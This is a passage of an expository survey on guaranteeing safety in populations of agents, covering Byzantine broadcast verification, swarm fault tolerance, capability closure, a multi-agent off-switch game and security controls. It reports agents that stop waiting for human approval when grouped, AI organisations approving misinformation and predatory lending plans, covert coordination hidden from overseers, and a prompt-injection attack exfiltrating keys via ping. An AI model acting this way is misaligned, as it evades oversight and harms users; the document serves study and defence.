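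The other way is to count the members in each state instead of tracking each member. If members run the same program, it makes no difference which of them is in which state. Ten agents with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, but only 66 possible sets of counts. That number still grows with the population, so the counts have to be grouped into ranges. An earlier method recorded only whether a state held no members, one, or more than one. John and colleagues needed finer distinctions, because fault-tolerant algorithms depend on whether a count has passed a threshold such as t + 1.

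### How John and colleagues verified a Byzantine broadcast

Their main example is a broadcast algorithm by Srikanth and Toueg, which many larger protocols use as a building block. Here t is the number of faults the algorithm is designed for and f the number that actually occur. Some members start out having received a message, and they announce it to everyone. A member that hears the announcement from t + 1 others joins in, because at least one of those must be honest. A member that hears it from n − t members accepts the message. John and colleagues checked three properties:

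- **No forgery:** if no honest member received the message at the start, no honest member ever accepts it.
- **Acceptance:** if all honest members received it, some honest member eventually accepts.
- **Relay:** if one honest member accepts, all of them eventually do.

No forgery is a safety property, while the other two are about liveness.

The model represents faulty members indirectly, by allowing each honest member to receive up to f more announcements than honest members have sent. This captures how lying members can affect a count without modelling the endless variety of their behaviour. The automatic proof depends on a separate argument, made by hand, that this replacement is justified.

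The next step replaces the numbers inside each member with ranges. The program only compares the number of announcements with t + 1 and n − t, so four ranges are enough: zero, 1 to t, t + 1 to n − t − 1, and n − t or more. Since n > 3t, the ranges come in the same order at every swarm size. Each member now has finitely many states, but there can still be any number of members, and the problem remains undecidable.

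John and colleagues use the same four ranges to count how many members are in each state. When a member moves, one count falls and another rises. When a count in the range from t + 1 to n − t − 1 rises by one, it may stay in that range or enter the next, and the model allows both. This gives a single finite system that simulates populations of every size, and an ordinary model checker can search it.

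A property that holds in this finite system holds for every permitted n, t and f. A property that fails in it may still hold for real populations, because the ranges are crude. For example, members of the finite system can leave a state one after another forever while the state's count never drops out of its range. When the checker reports a violation that no real population could produce, the tool rules out that behaviour and tries again. Some of these corrections need hints from the user, which the tool then checks. The Byzantine version needed six corrections for acceptance, eight for relay and none for the no-forgery property.

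John and colleagues also verified versions for milder faults. All the times include the corrections.

| Faulty members may | Condition | No forgery | Acceptance | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do anything | n > 3t | 3 s | 18 s | 21 s |
| Lie, but identically to everyone | n > 2t | 1 s | 5 s | 12 s |
| Fail to send messages | n > 2t | 1 s | 9 s | 9 s |
| Crash cleanly | n > t | 2 s | 10 s | 60 s |

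To their knowledge, this was the first automatic verification of a Byzantine algorithm for all system sizes and all permitted numbers of faults. The tool also found that all three properties fail with one more Byzantine fault than the design allows. If the bound is loosened to permit n = 3t, no forgery and acceptance still hold, but relay fails.

For example, with six members and t = 2, a member accepts after four announcements. Two of those may be false, so perhaps only two honest members have sent one, and the other honest members need three before they join in. With seven members, a member accepts after five announcements, so at least three come from honest members and the rest of the honest members join in.

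The algorithms here are short, and their members run identical programs. John and colleagues note that larger protocols typically run many such broadcasts together, and they planned to verify these larger protocols with compositional methods. The fault-counting approach would then also need the contracts of the previous section.

### What is decidable for robots on a ring

Timing can determine whether a proof for every size is possible. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies identical robots that move between positions arranged in a circle. The robots have no memory and send no messages. Each one looks at where the others are, computes a move, and takes at most one step. The number of robots is fixed, none of them is faulty, and the proof has to cover every size of ring.

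If the robots all look and move together, or if some of them do so together while the rest wait, a computer can decide whether they avoid bad positions such as collisions. These algorithms have to work from any starting position that isn't already bad, so if a collision is possible, some acceptable position leads to it in one step. The checker only needs to search for such a step, which it can write as a formula of simple arithmetic with the ring size left as an unknown.

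If each robot moves at its own pace, it may act on an old view of the ring, and the same question becomes undecidable. Sangnier and colleagues proved this using 42 robots whose distances from one another store the counters of a simple computer. One robot observes the ring when the computation starts but delays its move until the computation ends, and it collides with another robot if and only if the computation halts. They recover decidability for algorithms that tell at most one robot at a time to move. Whether the robots reach a goal is undecidable under all three kinds of timing.

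Sangnier and colleagues applied the method to published algorithms for exploring a ring without collisions. With robots moving in step, they proved the three-robot version safe on every ring with more than ten positions. For a version that uses as many robots as possible, they checked one ring size for each number of robots. They found it safe with 6 robots but found errors with 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12, and only the error with 5 was already known. These errors show that hand-written proofs can be wrong even when every robot is honest.

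### What share of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate

Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, asked what share of faulty robots a swarm of any size can tolerate. Their tool adds faults to a normal robot's program to make a second, faulty version. In that version, a variable may stick at its value, flip, drift up or down, or take a wrong value. Each run starts with a fixed ratio of faulty to normal robots, such as one to three, so the check covers only swarms with that ratio.

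One study tested the Alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together, with some of the robots faulty. Under the algorithm, a robot with at least two neighbours in range moves forward. If it loses contact it turns round, and when it regains contact it makes a random quarter turn and carries on. The faults affected the robots' direction, their detection of neighbours and their mode of motion. On a grid of 5 × 5 cells, every normal robot kept regaining contact when one robot in four was faulty, whatever the size of the swarm. With one in three faulty, the swarm could split and never regroup.

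This one-third figure comes from one movement rule and a particular list of malfunctions, and is unrelated to the Byzantine generals bound. An adversarial robot could do things that are not on the list, such as luring others away, so the result does not cover worst-case adversaries.

Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano later built a tool that computes the breaking point directly, roughly halving the time on the two harder examples. It gave 33% for Alpha and 50% for a task in which robots carry an object together and some may choose a wrong direction. These figures are imprecise because the tool checks small swarms, and the accompanying theorem fixes the ratio only to within one divided by the size of the largest swarm checked. For the carrying task, the largest swarm was two robots, so one faulty robot in two breaks the property, but the theorem does not rule out that a much smaller share would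 break it in a larger swarm. For Alpha, the largest swarm was four, so the theorem guarantees the property only for faulty shares below about 8%, which is weaker than the earlier result of one in four.

Many swarm algorithms also make random choices. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extend the method of counting members per state to such swarms, so that a tool can check statements about how likely an outcome is. The problem is undecidable in general, and their method includes behaviours the swarm doesn't have, so it sometimes gives no answer. They tried it on foraging robots and a jammed radio channel, among other cases, and know of no cutoffs for such systems. Their earlier paper, *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2020), added faulty robots to a foraging swarm.

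### Twelve robots and up to four attackers

In the Swarm Oracle study, Pacheco and colleagues tested a quorum rule on twelve small wheeled robots, which had to agree on the colour of a "valuable" landmark among three coloured ones. A robot can see colours from a distance but has to come within about 10 cm to read the tag that shows which landmark is valuable. It then sends a report, backed by a stake of some of its reputation tokens. All twelve robots keep copies of a shared ledger, which puts the reports in order and prevents any robot from staking the same tokens twice.

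A vote takes place once the reports on a proposal carry two-thirds of the tokens that could be staked on it, and the majority of those tokens decides the outcome. A higher threshold would let attackers holding less than a third of the tokens block every decision by staying silent, while a lower one could give them a majority of the tokens counted.

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with the real robots, 160 of them with one to four attackers. Some attackers sent false reports about which landmark was valuable, some withheld reports on the right one, and some did both. Others parked in front of the valuable landmark and shone blue lights to confuse the cameras. The swarm never accepted a wrong landmark. The time to agreement increased by less than 50% with one or two attackers, but rose sharply with three or four.

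In another 400 simulated trials, all with four attackers, the robots made a series of decisions. Robots on the losing side forfeited their stakes to the winners, and most settings also created new tokens for the winning side, which left silent robots with a smaller share. The average time to agreement fell from 6 minutes for the first decision to 3.7 minutes as the attackers lost influence. But these averages exclude five trials in which the attackers won early votes and ended up with more than 60% of the tokens.

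The failures are expected under the 3f + 1 rule, which allows only three attackers among twelve robots, whereas Pacheco and colleagues treat four as the most the swarm can tolerate. When eight reports are needed and four come from liars, one honest robot that misreads a tag can turn a 4–4 tie into a 5–3 vote for the wrong answer. Real robots misread tags and get stuck, so a designer who expects both accidents and attacks has to count both in f.

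The trials also provide little evidence about the worst case, since every attacker followed one of four fixed scripts. Pacheco and colleagues describe a cleverer attack, in which a robot copies the reports of reputable robots to collect tokens it has not earned. Such a robot could behave well until its group held more than a third of the tokens and then start to lie. They also regard physical attacks as an open problem. No voting rule can stop three or four robots from forming a wall in front of the landmark.

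### Language-model agents that have to agree

Classical theorems assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz et al., 2026) tested whether language-model agents do this when instructed in ordinary language. The agents exchanged messages in rounds and had to settle on one number, with no reason to prefer any particular one. Across hundreds of simulations, they often failed to reach a valid agreement even when no agent was adversarial, and larger groups did worse. A few adversarial agents reduced the success rate further. Most failures were liveness failures, in which the agents ran out of time or stopped converging. The agents seldom settled on a corrupted value.

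So keeping adversarial members below one third is not enough to give a group of language-model agents the one-third guarantee. The designer can restore it by having ordinary code, rather than the model, run the protocol. In Swarm Oracle, a fixed program on the ledger counts the votes, and a robot's judgement affects only its own report. The purchasing agents could work the same way, with code collecting signed votes and the language model deciding only how to vote.

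Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, are more optimistic. They found that language-model agents are more skeptical of wrong messages than traditional agents are. They also designed a voting method that gives more weight to confident answers, and reported good results with six of seven agents (85.7%) faulty.

This does not refute the bound of one-third. Their tasks have right answers that an honest agent can sometimes find alone, whereas the generals can rely only on one another's messages. The faulty agents also did not choose the most damaging behaviour available. In the test by Lee and colleagues, one agent that always claimed full confidence was enough to defeat confidence weighting. Under worst-case membership, an adversary can also attack any weight it can influence.

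### Agreement on a harmful action

Even a perfect agreement protocol guarantees less than the company needs. Neither of the generals' two conditions requires the order to be a good one. If a treacherous commander sends everyone the same disastrous order, the loyal lieutenants all obey it and both conditions hold. The no-forgery property that John and colleagues verified likewise ensures that at least one honest member received a message before anyone accepts it, but not that the message is true.

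Suppose a fraudster sends the company a convincing fake invoice in the name of a supplier on its approved list. All ten purchasing agents are honest, and they all read the invoice and vote to pay. The vote is valid, with three more approvals than the seven it needs. Requiring seven approvals protects the company against three agents that would pay a supplier not on the list, but only because each honest agent checks the list. The quorum applies the result of that check to the whole group, but it cannot improve the check.

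One response is to count deceived members as faulty, as Pacheco and colleagues do when they do not distinguish broken robots from hostile ones. The theorem then applies again, but f has to cover every agent that one forged invoice could fool. If all ten agents run on the same language model, the invoice may fool all of them.

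## The view that safe agents do not make a safe population

Contracts and quorums both build a guarantee about the population from facts about its members. Critics argue that those facts can all be true while the population is unsafe. In an April 2026 revision of their survey, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call multi-agent security "non-compositional" because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, as the ten purchasing agents did when they split up a forbidden purchase.

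Proponents of this view give four reasons. Agents know different things, so one can deceive another, and several can each hold a harmless piece of a secret. Connections between agents amplify small faults. A group can come to act like an agent with goals of its own. Shared memory helps agents cooperate, but it also lets an attacker reach all of them from one place.

An experiment from an earlier report by Hammond and others illustrates how small faults build up. A language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At the start, a model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles. By the eighth rewrite, it could answer fewer than 60%. Each rewrite lost, on average, only about 6% of the answers that were still correct, so an inspector who compared each version with the one before might have passed them all.

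In the August 2026 post *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson points out that a group may lack a good property that all its members have, such as willingness to be shut down, and may have a dangerous capability that none of them has. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had found in 2024 that two language models used together could complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone.

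The weak version of this view is that safe members are not enough by themselves to make a population safe, which a single counterexample can prove. The strong version is that guarantees about members never carry over to the population. Anderson does not go that far, writing only that safety is "often" non-compositional. The spending limits of the company's honest agents refute the strong version, because they add up to a limit on those agents' total spending. The useful question is what else has to be true, besides the safety of each member, for the population to be safe.

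### Capabilities that exist only in combination

The simplest theorem on this subject is in Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026). The paper models capabilities as points connected by rules, each with one or more inputs and one or more outputs. A rule fires only when all its inputs are present, and its outputs then become available too. Capabilities remain available after a rule uses them.

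The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A. We compute it by starting with A, then repeatedly firing every rule whose inputs are all present and adding the outputs, until nothing new appears. Every round except the last adds at least one capability, so the process must stop.

Spera's example is a travel assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, reading the traveller's request and looking up their profile.

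| Round | Rules that fire | Capabilities so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2 |
| 1 | Request → flight search, hotel search, visa check | 5 |
| 2 | Profile + flight search + hotel search → best price | 6 |
| 3 | Best price + visa check → flight booking; best price → hotel booking | 8 |
| 4 | Flight booking + hotel booking → itinerary; flight booking → insurance; hotel booking → local activities | 11 |
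| 5 | Flight booking + hotel booking + insurance → discounted package | 12 |

Suppose two agents each hold one of the starting capabilities. The agent that reads requests can reach only four capabilities by itself, because the price rule also needs the profile. The agent with the profile can reach only the capability it already has, but together the two agents can reach all twelve.

The same thing can happen with capabilities that nobody should have. Spera marks some capabilities as forbidden and calls a set safe if its closure contains none of them. The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, which produces f from u₁ and u₂ together. Then:

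*cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.*

Each agent is safe alone, but the two together are not. At the company, u₁ could be the ability to add a supplier to the approved list, u₂ the ability to pay any supplier on the list, and f the ability to pay a stranger. Accountants give the first two abilities to different people so that neither can pay a stranger alone, but this fails if the two collude.

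The counterexample depends on a rule with more than one input. If every rule has a single input, each reachable capability traces back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. Any agent that holds that starting capability could follow the whole chain by itself. So *cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)*, and safe agents always make a safe group.

Spera examined 900 records of tasks that use several software tools, taken from two public collections, to find out how often the single-input condition fails in practice. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% in the first collection and 36.5% in the second), at least one step needed several earlier results together. These were ordinary dependencies, like the price search that needs both flights and hotels, so the figure shows how often separate checks could miss something but not how often they miss something dangerous. An automatic rule found the dependencies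 in the first collection. Spera has yet to repeat the study on two further collections.

### Checking the combination

Computing a closure takes time proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the maximum number of inputs per rule. A system with 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three inputs needs only a few thousand basic steps.

Spera's proof also shows that deciding whether a particular capability emerges from a combination is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Splitting the work among many processors probably cannot speed it up much. The three-capability example already shows why auditing each agent separately is not enough. Spera offers P-completeness as an explanation, but that result concerns the speed of parallel computers.

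Another complexity claim in the paper appears to be wrong. Spera calls an unsafe set minimal if removing any one capability makes it safe, and claims that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method very unlikely. But we can check the definition quickly by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each capability left out. For a set of 20 capabilities, that takes 21 closures. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long, because there may be so many. If a forbidden action needs ten things and there are two ways to get each, there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets of starting capabilities.

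The paper also claims that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, which its counterexample contradicts. Adding u₂ to an empty set makes one new capability available, while adding it to u₁ makes two available. Neither mistake affects the counterexample.

Spera concedes that the failure is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into powerful ones. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) shows that the capability model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language, so existing database methods can update a safety analysis when an agent gains or loses a tool, without starting again.

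The paper also offers a remedy, which is to pool the capabilities of all the group's members and compute one closure. The group is safe exactly when this closure contains nothing forbidden, or equivalently when the pool contains no minimal unsafe set. This check takes little computation for anyone who knows the capabilities and the rules.

This check also works under worst-case membership, because the closure assumes that agents share everything they have and take every available step. A safe pool therefore stays safe whichever agents the adversary controls, even all ten. It also stays safe if an agent is removed, since every subset of a safe set is safe.

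The check is only as reliable as its list of capabilities and rules. Someone has to notice in advance that being able to both add suppliers and pay them is dangerous. An agent that writes and runs its own code may have capabilities that nobody listed, and an adversary may bring a tool that adds a new rule. The model also leaves out amounts, so it can record that an agent can pay, but not that the agent has already spent 60 of its 100.

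Someone who works with contracts could also reply that the counterexample works only against contracts that omit an assumption. The agent that adds suppliers can guarantee that its work never leads to a payment to a stranger only by assuming that whoever pays will check the supplier first. The paying agent makes no such check, so its contract cannot guarantee one, and an engineer who wrote out both contracts in full would reject the pair. The counterexample does show that testing each agent alone is not enough to establish that they are safe to deploy together.

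### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe as a group when no new capability appears, because they change their behaviour in response to one another. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

The argument starts from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. In the game, an agent has a plan but is unsure how much good or harm the plan would do. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the plan or switch the agent off. The human knows the plan's true value, so waiting protects against harmful plans. But the human makes mistakes and sometimes blocks good plans.

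In Agrawal and colleagues' version, the human approves a plan worth u with probability *e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)*, where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 1, the human approves a plan worth 1 about 73% of the time and a plan worth −1 about 27% of the time.

Suppose the agent's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent is willing to wait exactly when:

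*|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.*

If σ and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that expects its plan to be worth 0.48 gets 0.48 by acting and about 0.49 by waiting, so it waits. An agent that expects 0.6 acts without asking, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off without asking. A more reliable human, with β = 0.5, would raise the threshold to 1.

With several agents, each one's best choice may depend on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can expect to gain by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off. They leave out equilibria in which agents choose at random. They judge an agent individually by supposing that all the others have switched off.

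Corrigibility does combine if utilities add, meaning that two actions together are worth u₁ + u₂. When both agents wait, the human can approve both plans, either one alone, or neither. Since *e^((u₁ + u₂)/β) = e^(u₁/β) × e^(u₂/β)*, the probability of approving both is the product of the probabilities of approving each, as if the human decided on each plan independently. The second agent's plan then adds the same expected amount whether the first agent acts, waits or switches off, so it does not affect the first agent's choice. Agrawal and colleagues proved that under this condition a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each member is, for practically any beliefs.

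The proof also shows that each agent remains willing to wait, whatever the other does. If utilities are additive, an adversarial member can refuse to wait, but its actions cannot give an honest member a reason to refuse.

The theorem can fail even if the values of the agents' actions are only slightly non-additive. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum, and each agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4 alone. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so each agent waits if the other does. But if the other agent acts, each expects its own action to contribute 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, and the group is not corrigible.

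Agrawal and colleagues also give an example in which two agents under the same human manager each run an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split a fixed budget 40/60, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = β = 1. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
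|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, since waiting gives it 0.49 and acting gives it 0.48. If both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Agent 1 will keep acting, because its payoff is now −0.10 and would be −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Both agents acting is therefore the only equilibrium, although each would expect a better result if both waited. Waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

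The gain of 0.02 that starts this process is small, but the failure is clear-cut. When agent 2 acts, agent 1's action changes the result by 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.384, more than twice the 0.16 threshold for a contribution with that much uncertainty.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive case is a rare exception, and report similar failures with several other ways of combining utilities. The failures depend on human error, because if the human always chose the best option, waiting would be at least as good as acting in every case. The main analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and answer to one human. Agrawal and colleagues note that taking turns or communicating could make the problem better or worse. An earlier study, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and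 Bishop, found particular cases in which designers can induce corrigibility by choosing what the agents believe about the game and the human's rationality.

Language-model agents may not calculate expected payoffs as the agents in this game do, so the theorem does not predict how they will behave. It does show that agents that each waited when tested alone may not wait in a group.

### Organisations of language-model agents

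Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested real language models for a similar effect in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). They gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to "AI organizations", in which several agents built on the same model have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal. In the main comparison, none of the agents was adversarial.

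Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. Agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of similar roles and had to simulate the discussion, so that role-play alone would not explain any difference. A language model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

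With Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 runs per scenario, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business value and 2.92 points lower on ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

In one scenario, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities that kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer products instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation proposed concentrating on low-income postal areas and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

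A language model might have been a biased judge, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethics rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.57), but like the model, they scored single agents higher.

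The other two tasks needed no judge, because each system wrote a program and Shen and colleagues measured its results on test data over 50 runs. One program recommended news articles to maximise views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. The organisations' programs recommended more misinformation and missed more sepsis cases.

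Shen and colleagues identify two main causes. First, dividing up the work gave each agent a narrow task, and ethical limits that nobody wrote into the task tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles did raise concerns, but others ignored them and then dropped them from their emails. Second, reviewers failed to catch problems. In one news run, an agent planned to maximise misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent approved the plan, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. These explanations fit the results, but they come from reading transcripts, not from trials that removed one cause at a time.

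The gap did not depend strongly on how the consultancy was organised. Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and in some they told a share of the agents to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered the ethics score without a proportional gain in business value. These agents are the study's closest equivalent to adversarial members, but they followed a fixed instruction and did not look for the most damaging action.

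The choice of model made a much larger difference. The table shows how far organisations scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in two settings and did not change in the third. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap for Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly found none for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly. All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

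The Opus 4.5 results are evidence against the strong reading of non-compositionality, since a better model removed most of the gap in two settings. They also support the weak reading, because nothing in the single-agent scores showed that news recommendation would be the exception. Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic scenarios a single agent's good behaviour does not persist in an organisation, and they conclude that alignment does not compose "by default".

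### Safe populations with unsafe members

If the members' properties do not determine the population's, a population can also be safer than its members. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that designers might build multi-agent systems to be more robust than single agents. For example, under the rule that every payment needs seven approvals, three of the ten agents could not pay a stranger on their own, even if they were willing to.

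Their strongest objection is that agents can hide coordination inside ordinary messages so well that an overseer who reads everything still cannot tell it from harmless conversation. If so, a guarantee that depends on agents not colluding assumes something that nobody can check by watching them.

Pooling capabilities avoids this difficulty because the closure already assumes that the agents cooperate fully, so hidden messages add nothing. But a population that passes such a strict test has to give up many useful combinations of capabilities. The company could not let one agent add suppliers and another pay them, however honest both had been in testing, unless something that neither agent controls checked each new supplier before payment.

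## The view that guarantees should come from controls outside the agents

An independent check on new suppliers would let the company split purchasing between two agents without trusting either of them. Some security researchers would build every guarantee this way. They assume nothing about how the agents behave, and instead prove something about the software through which the agents have to act. In the notation used earlier, they set F = N, so that no honest members remain, and add controls C that the adversary does not run:

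*For every behaviour B of N: Traces( C ∥ B ) ⊆ P.*

The payment gateway, with its cap on each identity, meets this condition for the spending limit. Nobody has to argue that adversaries are few, and the company can replace an agent without redoing the proof. But controls can enforce only some properties, and they do nothing about an agent that bypasses them.

### Authority that an agent has to hold

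Most programs have far more authority than they need. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives the example of Solitaire, which needed only to draw in its window, receive clicks and write to one score file. But the usual operating systems ran it with all of the user's authority, so a corrupted copy could delete the user's files or search their email. Under the principle of least authority, each program gets only the authority its job requires.

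Miller's thesis describes the object-capability model, a way of programming that makes this principle enforceable. A program can affect the world only by sending messages along references it holds. A reference identifies an object and carries permission to use it, and no program can forge one. A program can have a reference only if it started with it, created the object, received the reference from its own creator, or received it from another program that already had access to both the program and the object. If two groups of programs have no link between them, their members cannot create one.

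That holds however the programs behave, as worst-case membership requires. An engineer can find the most that a group of adversarial programs could do by drawing the graph of references and following it as far as it goes, much as Spera's closure collects every reachable capability.

Miller also separates permission from authority. Suppose the agent that pays bills has access to the bank account and the agent that reads invoices does not. The reading agent has no permission to pay, but if the paying agent makes every payment it requests, the reading agent has the authority to pay, because it can cause payments. A list of who has access to the account would not show this.

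Following the whole graph gives a safe limit on authority, but it rules out many harmless arrangements. The limit becomes tighter if engineers also account for a few small programs whose behaviour they have reason to trust. One is the caretaker, which Redell described in 1974. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she gives him a reference to a caretaker, which forwards his messages to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Other forwarders pass on only certain messages, and the payment gateway is a forwarder that keeps a running total.

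The model also lets people cooperate without trusting each other. In one of Miller's examples, Max sells a calculator program to Cassie. She worries that it will send her financial data back to him, and he wants to keep his code private. If they both trust the platform, Max can supply the code in a sealed package, and Cassie can start a copy that holds only the references she chooses. She doesn't need to read the code, because the copy has no reference to Max and so has no ordinary way to contact him, whatever its code does.

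### What a monitor can enforce

The gateway watches each payment request and blocks some of them. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can achieve if it sees each step just before it happens and can only stop the run. He proved that it can enforce safety properties and nothing more. The argument takes three steps:

1. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so it must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
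2. It cannot see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it now, because the run might end before any later step puts things right. An unacceptable beginning therefore has no acceptable continuation.
3. It has to stop a bad run at some definite moment, so every unacceptable run has an unacceptable beginning of finite length.

Any rule that the monitor can enforce is therefore a safety property, as Alpern and Schneider define it.

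A monitor cannot enforce secrecy because whether a message reveals a price depends on what the agent would have sent if the price had been different, and the monitor never observes that other run. A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that still protects the secret. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file, and after that it halts the program if it tries to send any message, even a harmless one.

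A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Roughly, they proved that a monitor can enforce a property only if every violation results from an action it can stop. The gateway could refuse to pay a supplier for three days after the supplier's bank details change, but it could not guarantee that the company pays every bill within three days, because it cannot stop the deadline from passing. Ligatti and others have studied stronger monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, which lets them enforce some properties that are not safety properties. A gateway that could pay overdue bills itself would be a monitor of this kind.

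Schneider also showed that if one monitor enforces P₁ and another enforces P₂, the two together enforce P₁ ∩ P₂. The company could use one monitor to cap spending and another to restrict who gets paid, and prove each correct separately. But the theorem doesn't rule out a combined rule so strict that honest agents can't do their work.

### Three mechanisms for language-model agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and other organisations, applies this approach to language-model agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats a program. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but attackers have repeatedly bypassed it.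 The paper proposes three mechanisms that do not rely on this training alone.

The first is to separate instructions from data. Ordinary computers can mark a region of memory as data, so that text from an attacker does not run as code. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always defeat methods that rely on the model to tell them apart. Even perfect separation would leave problems. Agents often need to follow new instructions, such as those in the manual for an unfamiliar service. And an agent that ignores an attacker's instructions may still copy the attacker's account number into a payment.

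Least-privilege policies give an agent only the permissions that its current task needs. A phone app has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. An agent gets its task from a user in ordinary language, and the task may change while the agent works. Something has to translate the user's words into a precise policy, and current systems usually leave this to a language model whose output nobody validates.

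Permissions control whether an agent can read a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, keeps them attached as programs copy and combine it, and blocks actions that the labels forbid. For example, the labels might allow customers' addresses to reach a courier but not a public website. Nobody can yet tell reliably which of its inputs a language model used, so a cautious system gives each output the labels of everything the model has read. Soon almost all the data carries almost every label, and the system blocks harmless work. Designers can allow exceptions, such as releasing one piece of secret data or trusting one outside document for a stated purpose, but then someone has to decide which exceptions are safe.

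The paper also analyses eleven attacks on real products, all of which involved a forbidden flow of information. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for ping, which tests network connections. An attacker could use ping to smuggle out secret keys. The analyses identify a rule that each attack broke, but do not test whether a system could enforce all the rules and still be useful.

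### Populations of bounded agents

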